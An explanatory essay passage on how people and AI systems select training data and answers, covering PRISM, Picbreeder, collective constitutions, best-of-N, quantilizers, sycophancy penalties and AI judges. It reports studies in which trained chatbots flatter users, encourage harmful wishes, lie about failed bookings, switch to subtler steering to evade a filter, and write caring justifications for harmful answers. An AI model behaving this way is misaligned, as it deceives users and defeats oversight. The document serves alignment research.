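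They also claim that people are better at defining rational principles than at acting on them. As evidence, they cite the PRISM finding that people's stated preferences differed from their choices in conversation. The GPT-4o launch also fits their argument, because testers who worked from written principles had doubts that the user votes did not reveal. Outsiders can also read and criticise principles, which is much harder to do with the weights of a reward model.

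The PRISM evidence is weaker than this use of it suggests. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said they valued and why they chose an answer, but they warn that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Even if people's stated values and their reasons for choosing really do differ, that wouldn't show which preference is better. Someone who asks for frank criticism and then prefers a gentler comment may be giving in to flattery, or may have learned that frankness doesn't help them write.

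The case for observed preferences is strongest when people can't state their standard in advance. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, practitioners discovered some of their criteria only by grading answers. A principle such as "be honest but kind" also doesn't settle how blunt a comment on a beginner's poem should be, so a rater or a model still has to judge particular answers.

People also have to write the principles, and they can disagree as much as raters do. A company that writes them alone replaces thousands of raters with a few employees. If it surveys the public instead, the survey can have the same sampling and response biases that Rodemann and colleagues find in ratings. Citizens who deliberate over the principles still need a rule for settling disputes.

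The PRISM survey suggests that accuracy would be among the least disputed principles a developer could adopt. Most participants wanted factual answers, and developers can check answers against evidence even when raters reward a pleasing mistake. There was no such consensus on whether a chatbot should share its user's values. A written rule on that question would still favour some people over others, but those it disappoints could at least see who had decided and what they had chosen.

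## Can people and societies supply the candidates too?

Votes and written principles can only select from answers that have already been proposed. In the poem example, they could not have selected a comment on the faulty rhyme, because none of the candidates included one. If a model writes such a comment only once in 10,000 times, a developer who draws 100 comments has about a 1% chance of getting one. A teacher can instead write one and add it to the candidates.

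In 2001, Alex Kosorukoff described the human-based genetic algorithm, in which people select candidates, as in interactive evolution, but also create, alter and combine them. He developed the idea from Free Knowledge Exchange, a collaborative problem-solving project that began in Russia in 1998. Participants could add a solution, change someone else's, combine two or judge existing ones. The computer stored the solutions and chose which to show.

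| Search | Who creates the variation | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nature | Nature |
| Dog breeding | Nature | People |
| Interactive evolution | A program | People |
| Human-based genetic algorithm | People | People |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | A program | A program |

Wikipedia works similarly to Kosorukoff's algorithm, since editors change an article and anyone who dislikes the change can restore an earlier version. People can also propose candidates and let a program select among them, as researchers do when a standard test scores their ideas.

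### What Picbreeder's users found

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness and colour of every point. Users saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the program altered the networks that had drawn those to make the next 15. Users could publish a picture, and anyone else could start a new search from it, which was called branching.

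Users published over 10,000 pictures, according to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017). Many people with different aims often contributed to one line of descent, so the search didn't end when one person got tired.

Some of the best finds were accidents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding pictures from one that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. The surprise led him to novelty search, an algorithm that selects the candidates that differ most from earlier ones instead of those closest to a goal. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user breeds from a picture of an egg, gets a teapot and decides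 to pursue teapots.

Woolley and Stanley later ran an automated search for two of the site's pictures, a skull and a butterfly. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the search used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but couldn't reproduce either picture, probably because a picture's early ancestors may look nothing like it. A search that scores likeness to a car wouldn't favour an alien face, but a person might keep the face for its own sake.

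A search with a fixed target can still succeed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's numbers in small steps towards a goal, reproduces Picbreeder's pictures well if the network's layout is fixed in advance. But this requires already having the picture to use as a target, and Picbreeder's users found pictures that nobody had asked for.

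Earle and colleagues also replaced the users with an AI model that can read images. It branched, selected, rated and published for 2,000 sessions. In some runs, the researchers assigned it up to 1,000 personalities, each a short written instruction. Higher scores are better in this table.

| | Human users | One AI model | AI with 1,000 personalities | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to common objects | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
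| Variety in appearance | 0.681 | 0.614 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Variety in written descriptions | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.692 |

Without personalities, the AI's pictures were hardly more varied than random ones, because it published dozens of versions of the same few forms. Ten personalities didn't help much. One that favoured terracotta filled part of the collection with nearly identical reddish squares.

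With 1,000 personalities, the descriptions of the pictures became slightly more varied than those of the human collection. However, 10 to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that people couldn't interpret. An AI model wrote the descriptions, and it may have described these patterns in many different ways, which would raise the variety score without adding anything a person would value.

### Demonstrations and prompts

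In language-model training, people supply candidates most directly by writing demonstrations, which are example answers that the model learns to imitate. If demonstrations led the model to mention the faulty rhyme in one comment out of ten, a set of four comments would include at least one such comment 34% of the time, and raters could then favour it. The writer of a demonstration usually selects it too, because no one compares it with other answers before the model learns from it. A mistake in a demonstration therefore reaches the model without a rater reviewing it.

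People who write prompts also influence the candidates. If a model never receives a poem during training, it never produces a comment on one, so raters cannot shape how it comments on poems.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

People can also propose changes to the training method itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) compared human and AI proposals for training methods meant to reduce particular faults in small open models, such as sycophancy or deception.

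The 28 human researchers had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the faults. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven faults. The study's team then carried out each idea, training the model three times.

For each fault, a team of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours searching. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could also read each other's results.

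Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each fault. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counted as 50%. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. A method also scored zero if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

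| Fault | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best AI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | At most 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harm) | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but failed the ability check | 41% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | At most 15% | 79% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 5 | 0% | 96% |
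| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

On average, the AI teams overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and couldn't revise them, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of so many noisy scores also partly reflects luck, as on Chatbot Arena.

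The scoring makes this difference worse. A researcher whose method improved three benchmarks but not the fourth got zero and never learned why, whereas an agent could see the problem and fix it. The table therefore compares an AI search with single human proposals, and is weak evidence about whether people or AIs have better first ideas. For deception, the best human and AI ideas were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

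Chen and colleagues also gave AI teams human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. But every team began by reading research that people had written, so this doesn't show that the AI could do without human ideas. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that reading step lowered the result from 29% to 21%.

Starting from several ideas didn't preserve variety either. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each agent in a team a different human idea. At first, these teams' attempts were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 3.7 types of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and both kinds of team ended with little more than one type.

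The researchers see people choosing or building the benchmarks, AI agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods. The choice of benchmarks matters a great deal because a method that does well on one test may not do well on others. When one AI team worked on a single test of prompt injection, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but only 2% and −12% on two related tests that the team hadn't optimised for.

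### Principles from 1,002 Americans

A benchmark is a selection criterion, and the public can propose criteria too. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked a sample of US adults to write principles for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, whose written list of principles is called a constitution. The process had these steps:

1. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
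2. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.
4. A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns.
5. Each statement received a consensus score, the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other.
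6. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was about 0.72.
7. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
8. They trained one model with the public's constitution and another with Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

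Multiplying the shares gives a smaller group more influence than a simple vote would. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of people overall support it, but it scores only 0.57, so it fails.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly fair, because the score protects only the groups that the program finds. If 5% of the larger group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.95 and passes easily.

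About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, and did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. It was also more likely to explain why the moon landing was real, whereas the other model declined to answer.

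But it reflected the opinions of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often refused to take sides. People who want an impartial chatbot may therefore get one that reflects their own opinions less well.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed the principles, a gap *C3AI* (2025) also describes. The researchers didn't adapt the training questions to the public's constitution, so some of its principles may have had little effect on training.

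The participants could propose principles and vote them down. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, decided which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to word the result. They left the model to weigh conflicting principles.

### Drafts from a machine, rankings from a group

Participants in that experiment voted on separate statements and had no way to work out a compromise. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024, lets AI write the compromise. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through discussion. It works as follows:

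1. Each member of a small group, usually about five people, writes down an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule merges the predictions to find the most promising ones.
4. The members rank those drafts, and the same kind of rule picks a winner.
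5. Each member writes a critique of the winner.
6. The language model drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and the members rank these to choose the final one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Groups preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Members' opinions also tended to move closer together during the process.

A 56% preference is modest, but a program can produce drafts for many groups at once, which a human mediator can't. The change in opinions is harder to judge because people may have learned from one another's arguments, or a well-written draft may have persuaded them, as a writing assistant's suggestions did in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

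The machine generated every statement from people's opinions and critiques. People could reject a draft by ranking it low, but they couldn't submit their own. Their rankings determined the final wording, although the researchers had chosen the questions and no policy depended on the outcome.

### Notes that usual opponents both find helpful

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, applies public selection to published text. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X doesn't simply count the ratings. A program fits this formula to them:

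predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Viewpoints are numbers that the program calculates from past ratings, so that people who usually disagree get opposite signs. The last term accounts for the support that a note gets from people on its own side. The rest of the rating is split between the rater's generosity and the note's helpfulness, and X shows the note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is high enough.

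Suppose 900 raters lean one way and 100 the other. A partisan note pleases 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, while a more neutral note pleases 70% of each. The partisan note wins a simple count with 82% support against 70%. A simplified version of the formula, with the two viewpoints set at +1 and −1, instead scores each note by the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, which is 50% for the partisan note and 70% for the neutral one.

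In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI programs, as well as volunteers, write notes. Only people rate the notes, and those written by AI have to pass the same test as the others. No editor approves individual notes, so the formula, which X controls, determines which ones are shown.

AI writers can cover posts that no volunteer has time for, but they also increase selection pressure, because a developer can generate many notes and submit those most likely to win approval from both sides. The formula filters out notes that appeal to only one side, but not false claims that both sides find convincing.

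### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise it with help from about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

The participants didn't edit the Spec or vote on it. They judged examples instead:

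1. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. It prepared four answers to each, three of which represented different opinions.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants also wrote their own criteria for a good answer.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. It agreed with people about 80% of the time.
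4. OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

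Disagreement was concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic material and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The automated approach can handle far more people's rankings, but it depends on how one AI model interprets the Spec. A change to the Spec can improve the match with people's rankings by altering that interpretation, without capturing what people meant. OpenAI says the researcher noticed a point about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the AI missed.

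OpenAI didn't show participants the proposed changes, so they couldn't tell the company if it had misunderstood them. It had good reasons not to adopt their preferences automatically. Someone who judges a single political answer, for example, may not consider what happens if millions of people receive similar ones. But OpenAI also wrote the candidate answers, drafted the changes and made the final decision, so the public influenced the outcome mainly by ranking answers and explaining their rankings.

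### Pictures that people choose to keep

Society also selects training data without any organised process. The enlarged Midjourney pictures in JourneyDB are one example, and Ferbach and colleagues give others. LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images for training image generators, already contains some AI-generated ones. So do the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, whose makers selected images with a reward model trained on human ratings.

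A picture can pass through two rounds of selection before a new model learns from it. First its creator keeps it, and then a program estimates whether other people would find it attractive. Users propose pictures by writing prompts and reject most of what they get. The people who build the datasets decide what to include, and the developers decide which datasets to use.

The picks are hard to interpret. Someone may enlarge a picture because it is beautiful, funny or closest to what they asked for, and a collection of enlarged pictures doesn't record the reason or the three rejected ones. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem shows that, under its assumptions, training on such picks raises average approval even when each round also includes the original data.

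Picbreeder's users also chose by personal taste, but each published picture remained a separate starting point, so somebody could still find a use for an odd one later. An image generator learns from all the pictures together, so if few people enlarge pictures in a particular style, that style becomes rarer for everyone who uses the next model.

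## Which changes to the selection step reduce the drift?

Even when approval favours the wrong answers, a developer can limit how far each round of selection moves the model, mix in data from outside the loop, correct the scores, give the judges more information or replace them. These remedies address different causes of drift, so one that works against a reward model's random mistakes may do nothing about a preference for flattery that all the judges share.

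### Picking at random from the top

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and the reward model always scores them highest. Best-of-100 then returns a deceptive answer 63% of the time, since the chance that all 100 samples are honest is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the developer instead picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of answers, the pick is deceptive only 10% of the time.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start, so the expected harm can grow by at most that factor, which is 10 for the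 top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The table adds a measure of quality to the example. An honest answer's quality is the share of answers that score below it, and a deceptive answer's quality is zero. The last column shows the average quality if the top 1% were honest too.

| Rule | Deceptive answers | Average quality | Average quality if all were honest |
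|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Best-of-100 does worse here than taking a single answer at random. The quantilizer beats best-of-10 at about the same risk, because ten samples include nothing from the top tenth 35% of the time. If the developer could trust the scores, best-of-100 would do better than the quantilizer, giving 0.99 instead of 0.95 (last column).

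*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may turn up the rotten one. The paper then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. If 20% of a model's answers were deceptive and ranked highest, the top 10% would all be deceptive.

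*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that observes false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. In the simplest case, its average loss is close to zero when false rewards are rare.

Deceptive answers may not stay rare in a search loop. If the developer retrains the model on its top 10% of answers, as in the cross-entropy method, deceptive answers rise from 1% to 10% after one round. In the second round, they fill the top tenth, and the retrained model produces nothing else. The tenfold limit applies to each round separately, so two rounds allow a 100-fold increase. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

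Soft best-of-N is a more gradual version of the same idea. It draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(s × score). When the sharpness s is zero, every answer has an equal chance, and when s is very large, the highest-scoring answer is almost always picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the two rules on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, under three kinds of error.

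| Kind of error | Sharpness s | Tasks completed safely, best-of-N → soft | Safety violations, best-of-N → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive dynamics | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Over-responsive dynamics | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Output noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and no single sharpness was best in every case. A developer who doesn't know which error to expect would have to choose a sharpness in advance and might gain less.

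### Finding the point to stop

Stopping early requires evidence that quality has begun to fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that average quality changes direction at most once as best-of-N draws more samples. In the example above, it peaks at nine or ten samples and then falls. They describe this rise and fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

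The best setting is easy to search for because there is only one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this setting for best-of-N and soft best-of-N, but it requires the true quality of a sample of answers. A developer can measure this easily for arithmetic. For medical advice, it may take an expert's time, and for flattery, it takes a measure that the raters' approval hasn't influenced. OpenAI's new rule that a behaviour problem can block a launch also depends on this kind of separate measurement.

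Khalaf and colleagues also describe best-of-Poisson, a way to try out different strengths of RLHF without retraining. It draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Changing the average number drawn closely reproduces RLHF's target distributions under different KL penalties. If scores are evenly distributed, best-of-Poisson and the RLHF target with the same average reward differ by at most 0.007 in their KL divergence from the starting model.

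The best number of samples can be small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noisy, about the amount of disagreement among real raters, and best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples. A low average error in the reward model isn't enough to prevent this, because the model can be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong about a rare one. In a worst case from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the guaranteed minimum loss grows with the square root of N until it reaches a ceiling. Below that ceiling, four times as many samples double the minimum loss.

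A KL penalty discourages large changes to the whole distribution, but it can still let a rare answer become much more likely. If a model raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales the rest down evenly, the KL divergence is only 0.08. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10 points, while 99% of the output is as good as before.

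Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a model under a KL penalty can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming any more useful than it was at the start. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

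That finding is reassuring about extreme errors, but a small error can also do harm if it always favours the same answers. In the earlier chatbot example, where no score exceeds 1.5, the share of agreeable false answers is 11% if selection stops after two rounds, compared with 92% after twenty. But no stopping point makes the chatbot more accurate than at the start, because approval favours the false answers from the first round.

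### Mixing in reference data

Reference data dilute each round's picks. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop that starts from the reference distribution and in which people pick one of K samples. Let m be the number of picked samples for each reference sample. If m is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − m(K − 1)).

The limit exists because one round of picking can multiply an answer's share by at most K, and mixing in the reference data then reduces that gain. However many rounds are run, no answer can become more than 1/(1 − m(K − 1)) times as likely as it is in the reference data. With four samples per pick and 80% reference data, m is 0.25 and the limit is four times. In the chatbot example, agreeable false answers make up 5% of the reference data, so they could never exceed 20% of the chatbot's answers.

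The loop still keeps some of the gain in approval, but the guaranteed gain can be very small. In the chatbot example with the same settings, the average of e^r is guaranteed to rise by only 0.006 from its starting value of 3.04.

The effect depends on the amount of reference data. Wei and colleagues give a formula for the stable distribution when people pick from very many samples and their preferences stay fixed. For the chatbot example, with the starting answers as reference data, the formula gives these results.

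| Share of reference data | Blunt and correct | Warm and correct | Agreeable and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.1% | 26.3% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Using reference data for half of the data prevents most of the damage, but it also limits the change the developer wanted. The share of answers that are both warm and correct rises only from 25% to 30%.

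Both research groups tested reference data on the CIFAR-10 pictures. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of each round's data real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Wei and colleagues used 90% real photographs and let the simulated users' preferences change. The classes stayed close to equal whether the users initially preferred planes or cats, whereas without reference data the initial preference had taken over.

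Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leaves a single stable end state, whatever the starting point, but their proof requires far more reference data than they used. At the sharpness of choice in their main experiment, it applies only if fewer than one in ten billion training samples was picked. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case. The experiment suggests that much less reference data can be enough, but the theorem doesn't explain why 90% reference data worked.

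Reference data also cost money, and rare material usually costs more to collect. In a loop that started with a preference for planes, Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the pictures. They assigned these classes costs of 25 to 30 units per picture, compared with 1 for planes and cars.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes after 20 rounds |
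|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Classes chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

Choosing the contents well achieved the goal for a third less than the larger even mix. But the developer had to name the four classes in advance, and the method does not protect any class left off the list.

Reference data preserve faults as well as variety. In the chatbot example, false answers never fall below 5% because the reference data keep reintroducing them. Similarly, a developer who uses a base model's answers as the reference helps preserve that model's tendency to defer to a professor who is wrong.

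The reference data must also cover the situations where the drift occurs. This may be why the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues kept encouraging harmful wishes even when public safety datasets made up 75% of its training data. Those datasets covered other requests, so they probably did little to change how the model treated the users who rewarded encouragement.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

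Instead of weakening selection on every quality, a developer can correct the score for one known fault. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this in four steps:

1. They collected answers labelled as sycophantic or not.
2. They ran the answers through a reward model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading.
3. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from those numbers.
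4. They subtracted λ times the probe's sycophancy score from the reward. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did.

They then had a language model comment on 300 poems. In the request for each poem, the user said they really liked it, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the comments became positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it.

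Increasing the number of answers in best-of-N, up to 32, widened this gap under the original reward model but narrowed it under the corrected one, which penalised sycophancy. The measure would miss a model that overpraised every poem regardless of the user's opinion, and it doesn't show whether the comments became more useful. Papadatos and Freedman add that probes can be brittle, and that the method needs access to the reward model, which many companies keep private.

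Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with a false belief:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree with the belief, and m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct it. Both averages use answers the model gave before training. Of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one stays closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF.

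In the chatbot example, with β = 1/10 (equivalent to ten rounds of picking), the smallest penalty is 0.32 points. The last column of the table shows the results if the detector misses a tenth of the agreeable false answers.

| | No penalty | Penalty with a perfect detector | Penalty with a detector that misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 5.3% | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| Warm and correct | 38.2% | 83.4% | 74.6% |
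| Agreeable and false | 56.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

With a perfect detector, false answers stay at their original 5% while the chatbot becomes much warmer. Neither early stopping nor reference data achieves both in this example. With the imperfect detector, selection favours the false answers that escape the penalty. If the search continued to the equivalent of twenty rounds with the same penalty, false answers would make up 52% of the output.

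A good detector is hard to build because people often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support the belief by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a detector may exploit its errors. Their penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs a way to recognise false beliefs. Without one, the penalty would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

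In practice, a developer would probably use one penalty for all questions, which keeps agreement from rising on average but lets it rise on some. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's experiment as evidence that such penalties work, but it used best-of-N and didn't test whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

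A developer can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes for best-of-N. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and answer B scores 1.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Subtracting half the uncertainty leaves A with 1.25 and B with 1.5, so B is selected. The penalty mainly lowers the scores of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It would do little against flattery if thousands of raters had rewarded flattery in that data, because the reward model would then predict a high score correctly and with little uncertainty.

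### Giving judges more information

When judges reward a mistake because they can't see it, giving them more information can help, as the white lines did for the people judging the robot hand. Giving the judge the full passages also helped when Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment, but the judge in that training was a reward model, so the result doesn't show how much the passages would improve a person's ratings.

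An AI can also help by writing a critique that directs the rater to passages worth checking. A rater with three minutes to read a long passage might miss an invented statistic, but could check it if a critique had pointed it out. This relies on criticism often being easier than writing. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which models criticised and revised their own answers, and human evaluators rated the revised answers more highly. That research measured the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the people judging them. The critic also needs its own reward, and if raters reward critiques that sound convincing, it can drift towards what raters approve of, just as the model it criticises can.

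Another option is to ask users for a rating after they have seen the consequences. Someone who rates a booking assistant on arrival at the hotel will know whether the room exists, so a lie about the booking no longer earns approval. The delay slows data collection, and some users will never return to give a rating. It also becomes harder to tell which of the assistant's answers led to the rating.

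Delaying the rating doesn't help if the harm comes even later. In the risky-choice setting built by Williams and colleagues, the feedback came after a pleasant consequence, so the chatbot still learned to leave out the risks.

Waiting also gives the model more time to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve. Instead of waiting, a developer could show raters a simulation of what is likely to happen next. The rating would depend on the simulation's accuracy, and a model that produced its own simulations could earn approval by making them too optimistic.

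### AI judges with written instructions

An AI judge can apply a written principle to every conversation and has no wish to be flattered about its own poem. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from rules or other models, because it may avoid the raters' biases. Williams and colleagues tested AI judges as a filter on users' ratings. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the conversations before training, under one of four arrangements:

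- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the researchers discarded the conversations it rejected.
- The judge received a longer set of principles, like those in Constitutional AI.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded conversations that scored above 2.
- The judge received the general instruction, but the researchers used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

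Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four filtering methods was clearly best. Combining the five-point scale with using rejected conversations as bad examples didn't produce the sum of their separate benefits.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised and filtered out much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. This fits how selection works, since users still selected among the remaining conversations through their ratings, and the most pleasing ones were probably close to being filtered out.

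In the booking and advice settings, the judge often didn't recognise the harm. A judge that can see the error message can easily catch an assistant that says a failed booking succeeded, but an assistant that asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather could just be helping. This explains why the filtered assistant stopped lying and began to steer people away from booking. Williams and colleagues consider the new behaviour harder to detect, so a falling count of lies would have overstated the filter's success.

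Asking the trained model to reason before answering didn't solve the problem either. In its reasoning, the model almost never concluded that it should stop encouraging a harmful wish, and nearly always justified the encouragement as good for the user. An AI judge that relied on this reasoning could therefore receive a caring explanation for a harmful answer. The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

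AI judges also have preferences, as Earle and colleagues found when one AI model replaced Picbreeder's users and kept publishing the same few forms. Replacing a varied group of people with a single AI judge can therefore reduce variety even if the judge never rewards flattery.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods protect variety by having candidates compete only with others of the same kind. A common one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible candidates into a grid of niches by traits that the developer chooses. For short stories, one side of the grid might run from romance to horror and the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. Bradley and colleagues used language models for both the writing and the judging:

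1. The program picks a stored text at random.
2. A language model writes a new text similar to it.
3. An AI judge rates the new text's quality and decides which niche it belongs to.
4. The program stores the text if the niche is empty or if the text scores higher than the one already there.

Each niche keeps its own highest-scoring sample, so a good tragic horror story survives even if every happy romance scores higher. In the chatbot example, a grid with separate niches for agreement and correction would keep the best correction however popular agreement became. But it would still keep a warm correction over a blunt one, unless the developer also made tone a dimension of the grid.

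Over 2,000 steps, this search filled its niches with higher-scoring texts than any of the alternatives did. One of those alternatives kept only the 100 best texts of any kind. Human evaluators agreed reasonably well with the AI judge about quality and variety.

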